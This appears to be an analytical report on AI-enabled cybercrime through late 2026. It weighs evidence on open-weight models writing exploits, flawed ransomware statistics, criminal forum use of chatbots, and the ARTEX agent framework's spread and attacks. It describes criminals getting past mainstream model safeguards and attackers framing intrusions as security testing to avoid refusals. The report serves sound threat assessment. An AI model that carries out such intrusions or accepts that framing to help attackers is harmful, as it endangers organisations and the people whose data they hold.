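AI can already turn published software fixes into working exploits. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with the browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the source code before the update reaches users. The model GLM-5.3 used such fixes to write working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

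At that price, criminals would be less likely to run short of fresh exploits, which was one reason exploit kits declined. The work-averse attacker model predicts that criminals will replace their exploits sooner if new ones are cheaper. But in 2010 and 2011, dealers charged $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers. At those rates, a $1,000 exploit would have to infect about 5,600 to 10,000 machines before the update arrived to pay for itself. Criminals who extort companies could recover the cost from a single victim.

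AI may also create more flaws for attackers to exploit. Hughes and colleagues point out that companies now use AI to write code, some of it poor, and that attackers can now also manipulate the companies' own AI systems.

### The open-weight delay

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

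Other estimates are similar. Lyptus put the delay at 5.7 months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but on long attacks in AISI's cyber ranges it matched only a seven-month-old one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

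If the delay stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy results by about May or June 2027. The delay could be longer, because AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of April 2026.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy, and users can often train away its refusals. That may be unnecessary with GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer can't undo a release but can delay it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 by first giving it only to selected security partners.

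Attackers also depend much less on a supplier with a downloaded model than with a leaked kit, provided the agent can write its own exploits. The leaked copy of Blackhole soon became outdated without its developer's updates. Running an agent takes computing power, but AISI estimated that a long attack in its range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

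Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this progress that it is no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. That conclusion goes further than the evidence if the newest closed models remain well ahead, because a half-year lead can be long enough to fix many of the flaws those models find.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, often earlier than attackers and with the developer's help. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, divides defensive uses into strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intruders, and automating the response.

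There is direct evidence for the first use. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A system's owner has advantages over an attacker, including full access and no need to hide.

Detection looked weaker in a test of models from early 2026. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that the security company Simbian asked them to find traces of 105 attack procedures in records of real attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 46 per cent, below the pass mark of 50, and every model missed whole categories of attack. Simbian sells AI for defence and chose the pass mark itself, so the ranking of models is more informative than the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 did well as an automated defender in the experiment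 with opposing agents, but blocking an attacker in a small simulated network may be easier than recognising one in a large set of records.

Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders might not be able to afford the best AI for everything they own, while attackers can use it on just one part. Prices for some models have since fallen, but that helps both sides.

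In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, including the NCSC, wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already making threats faster and more sophisticated. This implies that attackers gain more in the short term, which is plausible because an attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a company may need weeks to test and install a fix. The NCSC had earlier forecast a divide, in the period to 2027, between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

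When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders expected time to prepare before others had similar abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up within a month. After Zero Energy, NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk calculation had changed.

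According to a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to whatever people still do better, such as recruiting insiders. If companies keep losses flat by installing far more updates every year and paying for AI that watches their networks, the lasting extra work and expense still count as a change.

### From the laboratory to crime

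Hughes and colleagues object that laboratory experiments don't reliably predict what criminals will do. Their example is Rowhammer, a very complex attack on computer memory that researchers have shown to work but criminals rarely use. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that are impractical for most criminals, and a method that works may still not increase profits. Ready-made scripts may also be cheaper than AI.

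This argument predates the Zero Energy results, which weaken parts of it. Rowhammer requires expertise from its user, whereas AISI's models worked out the attack themselves, and a larger budget improved earlier models' results without any extra skill from the operator. The cost is also no longer obviously prohibitive. The median GPT-6.2 run cost $168, while brokers charged an average of $439 in 2026 for access to a hacked network. This comparison favors the agent, because the brokers were selling access to real companies and no one sells criminals GPT-6.2 without its safeguards.

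Exploit kits are also a counterexample to the objection, because criminals widely used other people's research once someone had packaged it. Laboratory results may therefore be a reasonable guide to what criminals could eventually buy, but a poor guide to when they will want it. Attackers have used agents in real intrusions since at least 2025.

The economic half of the objection is harder to answer. Ransomware gangs already pay so little for access that free break-ins would save them hardly anything. They could attack more companies, but when CL0P did that, a smaller share of its victims paid. In Zero Energy, the test ended once the model controlled the research systems, but a ransomware gang would still have had to persuade the company to pay.

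## Checking claims about criminals' use of AI

Controlled tests show what AI models can do to a simulated network. Evidence of how often criminals use them against real ones comes from surveys of victims, security companies' counts, forum posts and collections of published incidents, and it conflicts. In October 2026 a news headline linked AI to 84 per cent of ransomware attacks. But researchers who read thousands of criminal forum threads, with data up to July 2026, found little sign of disruption. Five questions help in judging any such claim.

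1. What counts as AI use? A gang that translates a ransom note with a chatbot uses AI, and so does a gang whose agent breaks into a company by itself, but the agent replaces far more skilled labour.
2. Out of how many attacks? A share of surveyed victims, a share of famous gangs' attacks and a share of all attacks can be very different numbers.
3. Compared with what? If the criminals would have done as well with a ready-made script, AI gave them no uplift.
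4. Who gains from the claim? A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to look up the original data.
5. When did somebody collect the data? Publication can come a year later, and AI models improved a great deal within 2026 alone.

### Michelangelo, 6 March 1992

These questions would have been useful well before AI. An antivirus vendor predicted that the Michelangelo virus would bring down five million computers, which was 500 to 1,000 times the actual number.

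Comparing the total of five million Michelangelo infections with IBM's data would have raised doubts in advance. In the companies IBM monitored, about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus of any kind from outside in the last quarter of 1991. At that rate, five million new infections in a quarter would have required five billion PCs, nearly one for every person alive. The comparison is rough, because infections could last longer than a quarter and were probably more common in homes than in the well-run companies IBM monitored. But even at 50 times IBM's rate, five million infections would have required 100 million PCs, and that rate covers all viruses, while Michelangelo was only one of hundreds known.

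The vendors argued that their warning had prevented the disaster. The forecast could only have been right if people who heeded the warning saved at least 99.8 per cent of the threatened computers in time. Some of them surely did remove the virus, but it is hard to believe that they saved so many. Either way, antivirus companies gained from the forecast, through sales beforehand and credit afterwards. Unlike most claims about AI, the forecast included a number and a date, so anyone could check it the next day.

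### The 80 per cent figure

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* that AI drove 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, or 80.83 per cent. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the company Safe Security.

The paper labelled eight gangs "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those gangs, without looking for signs of AI in each attack. The eight gangs' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,272.

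The total of 2,811 is just as odd, because it exactly matches the number of attacks in 2024 by ten gangs that the paper later lists as "AI-associated". Those ten are the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The 80 per cent therefore appears to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by the ten, with every other ransomware operation left out. FinCEN, by comparison, counted 267 ransomware variants between 2022 and 2024.

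| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source the authors cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | – |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | – |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
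| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's note on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's report on the gang's use of AI |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

For Akira, the paper cited a prediction about the year after the attacks it counted. FunkSec is the only gang for which the paper cited a report specifically about existing use of AI, and it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total.

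Their definition of AI was also very broad. They described WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading malware from 2017, as AI-powered. They also said LockBit's ransomware used AI models to choose the best times to attack, such as nights, weekends and holidays, though an attacker can pick these from a calendar without AI.

In the paper's own figures, the eight AI-enabled gangs carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024. That increase of ten is not the "dramatic surge" in ransomware that the paper describes. If AI had made these gangs much more productive, the total should have risen by more, although police action against LockBit and ALPHV may have hidden some growth.

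The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive, real-world data. Security researchers then read the paper's method. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, objected that the paper had, without any evidence, described almost every major group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note about an update. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

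The withdrawal leaves the 80 per cent figure without support, but it doesn't show that the true figure was near zero. Beaumont also said that the claim about the gangs was untrue, and his monitoring is better evidence than the paper's. But someone who watches a gang from outside can easily miss a member who asks a chatbot for help.

### The 84 per cent figure

A similar number appeared a year later in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The headline refers to attacks, but the article's first sentence refers to surveyed victims. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to a network. According to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026), the 1,200 respondents were IT and security professionals at organisations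 that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

The share of victims that saw AI in an attack can differ from the share of attacks that involved AI, because 69 per cent of these organisations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year. Suppose that, of 100 organisations, 31 suffered one attack and 69 suffered two, making 169 attacks. If 84 of the organisations each saw AI in one attack, 84 per cent of victims encountered AI, but only about half of the attacks involved it. Semperis's website nevertheless presents the share of victims as a share of attacks.

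Semperis counted any attack that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reported that 40 per cent of respondents suffered an "AI-based" attack and that attackers exploited the AI agents or systems of 44 per cent. These add up to the headline figure of 84 per cent, which may be a coincidence. If Semperis did combine them, more than half of that figure comes from attacks on victims' own AI. Such attacks don't necessarily involve criminals using AI, since a criminal can break into a company's chatbot with a stolen password.

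Respondents also had to judge whether attackers had used AI, which they mostly couldn't see. A victim can read a phishing email but usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it. A company can more easily establish whether attackers exploited its own AI systems, because it may have logs.

Semperis surveyed only organisations where an attack had succeeded, so the survey can't show whether AI made success more likely. If criminals also used AI in 84 per cent of their failed attacks, its use made no difference to the success rate. The sample is also unusual in how many organisations had paid a ransom. The share was 59 per cent, down from 69 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in 2024, while only about a fifth of cases among Coveware's clients ended in payment in the third quarter of 2026.

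Proofpoint (2026), which sells email security, surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April 2026 and reported that 65 per cent of organisations affected by ransomware believed AI had made the attacks more effective. To judge that, a victim would have to know how the attack would have gone without AI. Repeated surveys at least allow comparison over time. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders, is the seventh in a yearly series whose first editions predate ChatGPT. A change in recovery costs or data encryption since those editions would be more informative than victims' guesses about what software the attackers used.

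Crime complaints give a much lower share than the ransomware surveys, though for a wider range of crimes. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI logged more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about 5 per cent of the $16.6 billion it gives for American losses to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. This share is rough because the two amounts come from different years. Many victims of a cloned voice also never learn that it was a clone, and other victims may blame AI for fraud that didn't use it.

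### Growth without a starting point

The security company CrowdStrike has reported that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled. Readers can tell little about scale from a growth rate alone, because a rise from 10 attacks to 19 and a rise from 10,000 to 19,000 are both near-doublings. They also need the dates of both counts, since a near-doubling before agentic attack frameworks came into use has different implications from one afterwards.

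Anyone reading such a figure should check whether the company labels attacks one by one or by gang. Labelling by gang can make the count of AI-enabled attacks rise even when the gangs' behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose gang A carries out 100 attacks a year and gang B 90, and analysts know only that A uses AI. They count 100 AI-enabled attacks. The next year both gangs do the same, but an analyst discovers that B has been asking a chatbot for help. The count rises to 190, and the company can truthfully report 90 per cent growth in attacks by AI-enabled gangs.

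### WormGPT and FraudGPT

In 2023, sellers advertised WormGPT and FraudGPT to criminals as chatbots without ChatGPT's safeguards. Researchers call such products "Dark AI". One advertisement from early 2023, in the forum collection that Hughes and colleagues studied, promised customers anonymous help with almost any illegal activity. Alarm about these products gave sellers free publicity, security companies a new threat to sell protection against, and journalists a story.

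Forum users showed a lot of interest but reported little success. Most threads were requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. People who had tried the products complained that the code didn't work unless the user was already an expert. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the products had helped beginners learn to hack or build working tools.

In 2024, the self-described developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. It ran on GPT-J 6B, a model anyone could download, and they said customers could get the same results or better from ChatGPT. They were complaining about press coverage at the time, so they had a reason to play the product down, but the more critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion.

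Counting AI services for criminals exaggerated their variety, much as counting variants does for malware. In 2023 work cited by Hughes and colleagues, Lin and colleagues examined 212 services offering language models for crime and found that they relied on only eight underlying systems.

Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, as users turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models. By late 2024 many were frustrated because methods that worked often stopped working within days or weeks. The safeguards seemed to slow beginners down. However, WormGPT's failure is a poor guide to 2026, because its sellers had a weak model. Someone who repackaged a recent open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 would have a much better product.

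### What forum users did with AI

The largest study of the subject supports the sceptics. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

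The researchers drew 300 of the threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. They used a language model running on their own computers to pick out the remaining 2,603 as being about vibe coding. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. When they used the language model to sort threads more finely, for example into those where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, it was nearly always wrong.

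On its own, the sample the language model chose would have suggested that criminals talked about AI mainly as a programming tool. Comparing it with the other samples revealed much more common uses that the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

Their findings differ by kind of crime.

| Kind of crime | What forum users did with AI | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware and attack tools | Experienced coders saved time on ordinary programming | Beginners could not find or repair mistakes; ready-made scripts were easier |
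| Running booters, botnets and servers | Hardly mentioned AI agents before 2026 | Older tools could already automate much of the work |
| Spam websites that earn advertising money | Generated articles in bulk | Google ranked poor pages low, and chatbots took visitors away |
| Romance scams and paid sexual chats under a false identity | Wrote messages, made pictures and cloned voices | Customers and victims grew suspicious; few newcomers earned much |
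| Fraud against companies with faked voices or video | Mostly discussed news reports | Unknown, because professional groups rarely discuss it there |
| Harassment with faked nude pictures | Sold pictures for about $1 each in 2023 | Safeguards on mainstream models, which left a market for paid services |

Spam websites are a good example of heavy AI use with little gain. From 2024, their operators complained that income was falling because readers asked chatbots instead of searching, or read Google's AI summaries instead of clicking through to a site. They responded by using AI to produce more pages, each of which earned less. A count of AI use would show rapid adoption, although many adopters were trying to make up for losses that AI had caused. Other schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

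The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw or make malware harder to detect. They also found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. Experienced users often mocked beginners who posted AI-written attack code.

The researchers then took a second sample, up to 10 July 2026, and read 575 threads. The number of threads matching their search had grown to 175,290. If they collected both samples in the same way, forum users started about 2,600 such threads a month up to December 2025 and 11,000 a month afterwards, a fourfold rise in talk about AI.

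The change in practice was smaller. From January 2026, many forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, as ordinary software companies did, but mostly for generic code. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and others announced finished AI-assisted projects but found no way to make money from them. Prices for programming work fell. Some users discussed agents, mainly for dull maintenance and for running fake accounts.

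### Between the two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues set out their two scenarios before turning to the evidence. They called the gang-in-a-box scenario the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, as a reminder of how much fiction shapes fears of AI. They called the other scenario, in which AI gives modest help with coding and paperwork, "Vibercrime" because the name sounded faintly ridiculous.

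The researchers would have expected sellers to offer AI services for running booters, managing botnets or cashing out if the Stand-Alone Complex scenario were arriving, or at least forum users to share guides. They found no such market in the data up to December 2025. Earlier innovations had quickly produced one, so its absence is some evidence against the scenario.

Vibercrime, the modest scenario, fits better but not perfectly. The researchers saw no significant lowering of the skill barrier up to December 2025, so even the glut of beginners' products it predicts had not yet arrived. The unsold projects and falling prices of early 2026 look more like the start of it.

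### Putting the sceptics to the same test

The forum study is better evidence than the headline figures of how AI compares with what criminals already had, such as ready-made scripts and programming websites. It is much weaker on totals, because the researchers counted threads, not crimes, so no figure in the study gives the share of attacks that involved AI. The count of threads on identifiable AI topics, which never exceeded 100 a month up to December 2025, is also too low, because the researchers' statistical model missed some threads. When they checked it against boards devoted to AI on one forum, it had failed to assign 44 per cent of the threads to any topic.

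Forums also over-represent less skilled criminals, because beginners have more reason than professionals to ask strangers for help. One forum user said that the successful minority would never want to draw attention to their work. The researchers left out states and organised crime groups.

The researchers reply that people on these forums had good reasons to boast. AI was a fashionable topic, sellers would have advertised real results, and anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would have won admiration. How convincing this is depends on who has the method. Suppose a successful AI tool sold to beginners would leave traces on the forums nine times out of ten. Finding none then cuts the odds that such a tool exists by 90%. If a professional gang's tool would leave traces only one time in ten, finding none cuts the odds by only 10%. The lack of traces is therefore good evidence that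 no such tool is being sold to beginners, but poor evidence that no gang is keeping one to itself.

Academics have interests too. A paper that argues that a popular fear is exaggerated attracts attention, and the researchers describe their work as critical of the AI industry. But they also reported that the industry's safeguards were working. That result favours the industry, which makes it less likely that they selected findings to suit their views.

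The study's biggest problem is that its data end too early. The main sample ended in December 2025 and the smaller one in July 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy and when agentic attack frameworks were only beginning to spread. The study is good evidence about criminals' use of chatbots and coding assistants, but it doesn't show what they did with agents in the autumn.

### Fraud on the Dread forum

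In a second forum study, Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud: technical capability, stolen data, techniques, forged identities, execution against banks, and extraction of the money.

Generative AI had spread quickly through the first three stages, where people exchange knowledge, but had largely not reached the last three, where they carry out the fraud and launder the proceeds. We would expect this pattern if the difficulty of cashing out limits cybercrime.

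The last three stages produced only about 9 per cent of the posts and comments, so they would contain few mentions of AI even if their members were just as interested in it. Mentions per post are therefore a fairer measure than total mentions. The measure should also leave out the years before ChatGPT, which make up more than half of the period.

A small number of people can also sway the results, because the 8.8 per cent of users who were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4 per cent of the content. A few hundred enthusiasts could make AI look pervasive in a community. Dread hosts discussion but no sales, and the researchers excluded the channels of particular marketplaces. A money launderer who uses AI to write paperwork has little reason to mention it on a forum. The study therefore shows where people talked about AI up to January 2026, and only indirectly where they used it.

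### A ledger of reported incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, covers later months and more capable attackers. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which, according to a published report, the attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. The ledger also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. In the table, AI "did attack work" if it ran the attack on its own or with some human direction. In the other incidents, it only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice.

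| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Neither chance nor weak evidence can explain the trend. If the true share in 2024 had been the same as in 2025, the probability of finding no cases in which AI did attack work among 27 incidents would have been less than 1 per cent. The compilers grade 146 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Even if all 33 suspected incidents were such cases from 2026, removing them would leave 46 of 144, or 32 per cent, still twice the share in 2025.

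A change in what people report could explain part of the trend. The early entries are mostly faked voices and videos, or AI companies' announcements that they had caught government hackers using a chatbot. By 2026, investigators knew to look for agents, and an attack run by an agent was more newsworthy than another cloned voice. The compilers warn that they are counting published reports rather than actual incidents.

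The 45 per cent is also a share of reported attacks with AI, not of all attacks. The ledger leaves out attacks in which nobody used AI, so it can't show whether AI did the work in one intrusion in ten or one in 10,000. Some entries are failed attempts, such as one in 2024 that used a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive, and each entry counts once whether it affected one victim or hundreds.

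Most of the 289 incidents depend on a single source. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and the compilers know of the other 31 only through an incident database. The grades don't solve this problem, because an AI company's own statement is enough for "confirmed" if it has evidence such as usage records. The company may well be the only one able to see how its model was used, but it has an interest in showing that it catches criminals. If the ledger kept only incidents with at least two independent publishers, it would lose 232, which could include all 79 cases from 2026 in which AI did attack work.

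The ledger and the forum studies may both be right, since the ledger includes government hackers and other skilled groups who seldom appear on forums. AI could be doing substantial attack work for a few capable attackers while most forum users still struggle to finish a project. In that case, neither the average forum user's experience nor a count of spectacular incidents would be a good measure of the danger.

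The newest entries need the most caution. Victims and investigators can take months to disclose an attack, so the entries probably still omitted many attacks from autumn 2026 on 17 November. The count for 2026 will probably keep rising as late reports are added, even if attacks do not become more frequent.

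## AI attack frameworks in use since mid-2026

ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through an intrusion, is the closest AI counterpart so far to the leaked source code of Zeus. Attackers were using it within weeks of its release in summer 2026. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but other people already had copies and kept distributing them.

The author, who uses the name Autumn-27, meant ARTEX for penetration testing, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The user connects it to one, such as Claude or DeepSeek, and ARTEX creates agents that specialise in different parts of an attack, as Cox explains in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary language. The agents then need little human input, according to the FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of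 ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

The FBI says ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. Either way, malicious use had begun by August. When taking the code down, Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks and said that malicious use went against the tool's purpose.

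### Copies after the withdrawal

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day. The original had collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, in ten weeks. The translation had nearly 18,500 by 24 November, and users had copied it more than 6,900 times, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). There is also a paid version, ARTEX PRO.

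Two security companies, Censys and Intezer, measured ARTEX's spread by counting its consoles, the web pages from which operators control it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported the first Censys figure, and the FBI alert cites a slightly later one.

| Count | Period | Consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, first figure | Reported 9 November | Over 1,400 |
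| Censys, figure cited by the FBI | Early November | Over 1,600 |
| Intezer, total | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer, first seen before the withdrawal | 1 June to 8 October | 831 |
| Intezer, first seen after the withdrawal | 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 |
| Intezer, online in the final week | Late November | About 4,200 |

The number of new ARTEX consoles per week was already rising steeply before the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 that predate the withdrawal must have appeared in September and the first week of October, at roughly 140 a week. The rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week. Ninety per cent of the consoles in Intezer's count appeared after the withdrawal, but given the earlier growth, this doesn't show that the withdrawal made ARTEX spread faster. News of the attacks may have attracted as many users as the withdrawal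 did.

The number of attackers is much harder to estimate. Intezer counted internet addresses, so an operator who moves to a new server counts twice, and the typical console stayed online for only eight days. The final week's figure includes less of this double counting. Many consoles also belong to researchers and to red teams, which organisations employ to test their defences by attacking them. Censys found that at least a tenth of consoles were running alongside other malicious tools. If a tenth of the 4,200 consoles belonged to attackers, there would be about 420 attackers, fewer than half the number of customers Blackhole's author reportedly had. The real number could be several times higher, because other attackers may use ARTEX on its own or hide their consoles.

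CyberStrikeAI has a similar history to ARTEX. The Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the framework's open-source version after attackers used it. Independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### The attacks

The FBI's November alert lists attacks using ARTEX on ten sectors, including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare. In some intrusions, the attacker went from choosing a target to holding administrator-level access in under three hours. That is faster than any AI model's run in the British test network Zero Energy. Most of these attackers used much cheaper models, but their targets were presumably easier.

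DeepSeek's "Flash" models were the most common choice on the attacker consoles that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to their low cost, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing. The autumn attacks are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could do in the same framework.

Financially motivated attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. They also attacked Japanese financial institutions, and Greig describes national scandals in both countries. But attackers earn nothing from stolen records until they sell or use them, and the FBI gives no figure for money lost.

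The alert's other leading example is an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. The FBI's copy of the alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint from six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The difference matters because the attempts could all have failed.

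An attack on the European Commission caused disruption but brought the attackers no known profit. The Commission noticed the first signs on 22 October, and its personnel systems reportedly had problems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators had found no broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission confirmed that the attackers used a public AI tool, which POLITICO identified as ARTEX. Some of the disruption came from the Commission taking several services offline to protect them.

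The Commission had also disclosed two other incidents in 2026, in January and March, before ARTEX was public. People could evidently attack the Commission without ARTEX, so the October attack can't count entirely as uplift.

Greig reports that Amazon's security staff found two further uses. Some groups stole customers' access keys for AI models and used them to run the agents that looked for more keys, so the victims paid to run the operation. Another campaign fed faked live video into identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges to try to get past them.

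On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agentic frameworks in general. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for all AI.) The notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cyber security agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, but gives no figure. The Swiss authorities reported five confirmed attacks involving AI agents.

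Unrelated failures in November made the danger look larger. Microsoft Outlook, JPMorgan Chase's payment systems and an internal network at the National Security Agency all had problems within days of the first alert, and a faulty upgrade grounded flights across the United States. In *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026), an FBI official said that none of these failures appeared to be connected to ARTEX.

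### The British assessment

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

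Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools the agents ran gave attackers no capability beyond a typical attacker's reach. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agents also send so many requests that defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect.

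An attacker can do far more damage with the same techniques by using them more often and more thoroughly, which is consistent with the FBI's description of attackers working at a scale they could not previously reach. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems reachable from the internet, one of which still has its factory password. A human attacker with time to check 50 has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. An agent that checks all 1,000 will find it. Across 100 such companies, the human would get into about five on average and the agent into all of them, without using any technique that the human lacks.

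The FBI said on social media that attackers were using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed", which is close to the NCSC's view. Both agencies also describe the activity as noisy, but the FBI says an alarm may come too late. An intrusion that takes three hours is over before a security team that needs eight hours can respond.

The two agencies seem to differ more about beginners. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex intrusions, while the NCSC compares the tools with what a typical attacker already had. Both could be right, since a beginner has more to gain than a typical attacker. But the cases the FBI names are weak evidence for its claim, because state-backed hackers were behind the ConnectWise attack and the alert doesn't establish the skill level of the people who attacked South Korean finance.

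Following the agencies' advice may also bring costs that loss figures don't include. The FBI wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards. Automatic isolation will sometimes shut down a healthy system. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Companies may therefore have to pay for both new automation and people to watch it.

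### Cairn, BOSSAI and 3AM

In the same months, a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used Cairn, another framework, to break into more than 100 company websites at about $50 in AI fees per attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). Each break-in cost close to $50 only if almost every attack succeeded. If one in ten did, each break-in cost about $500, more than the $439 that access brokers charged on average. Control of a website is also usually worth less than access to the company's internal network.

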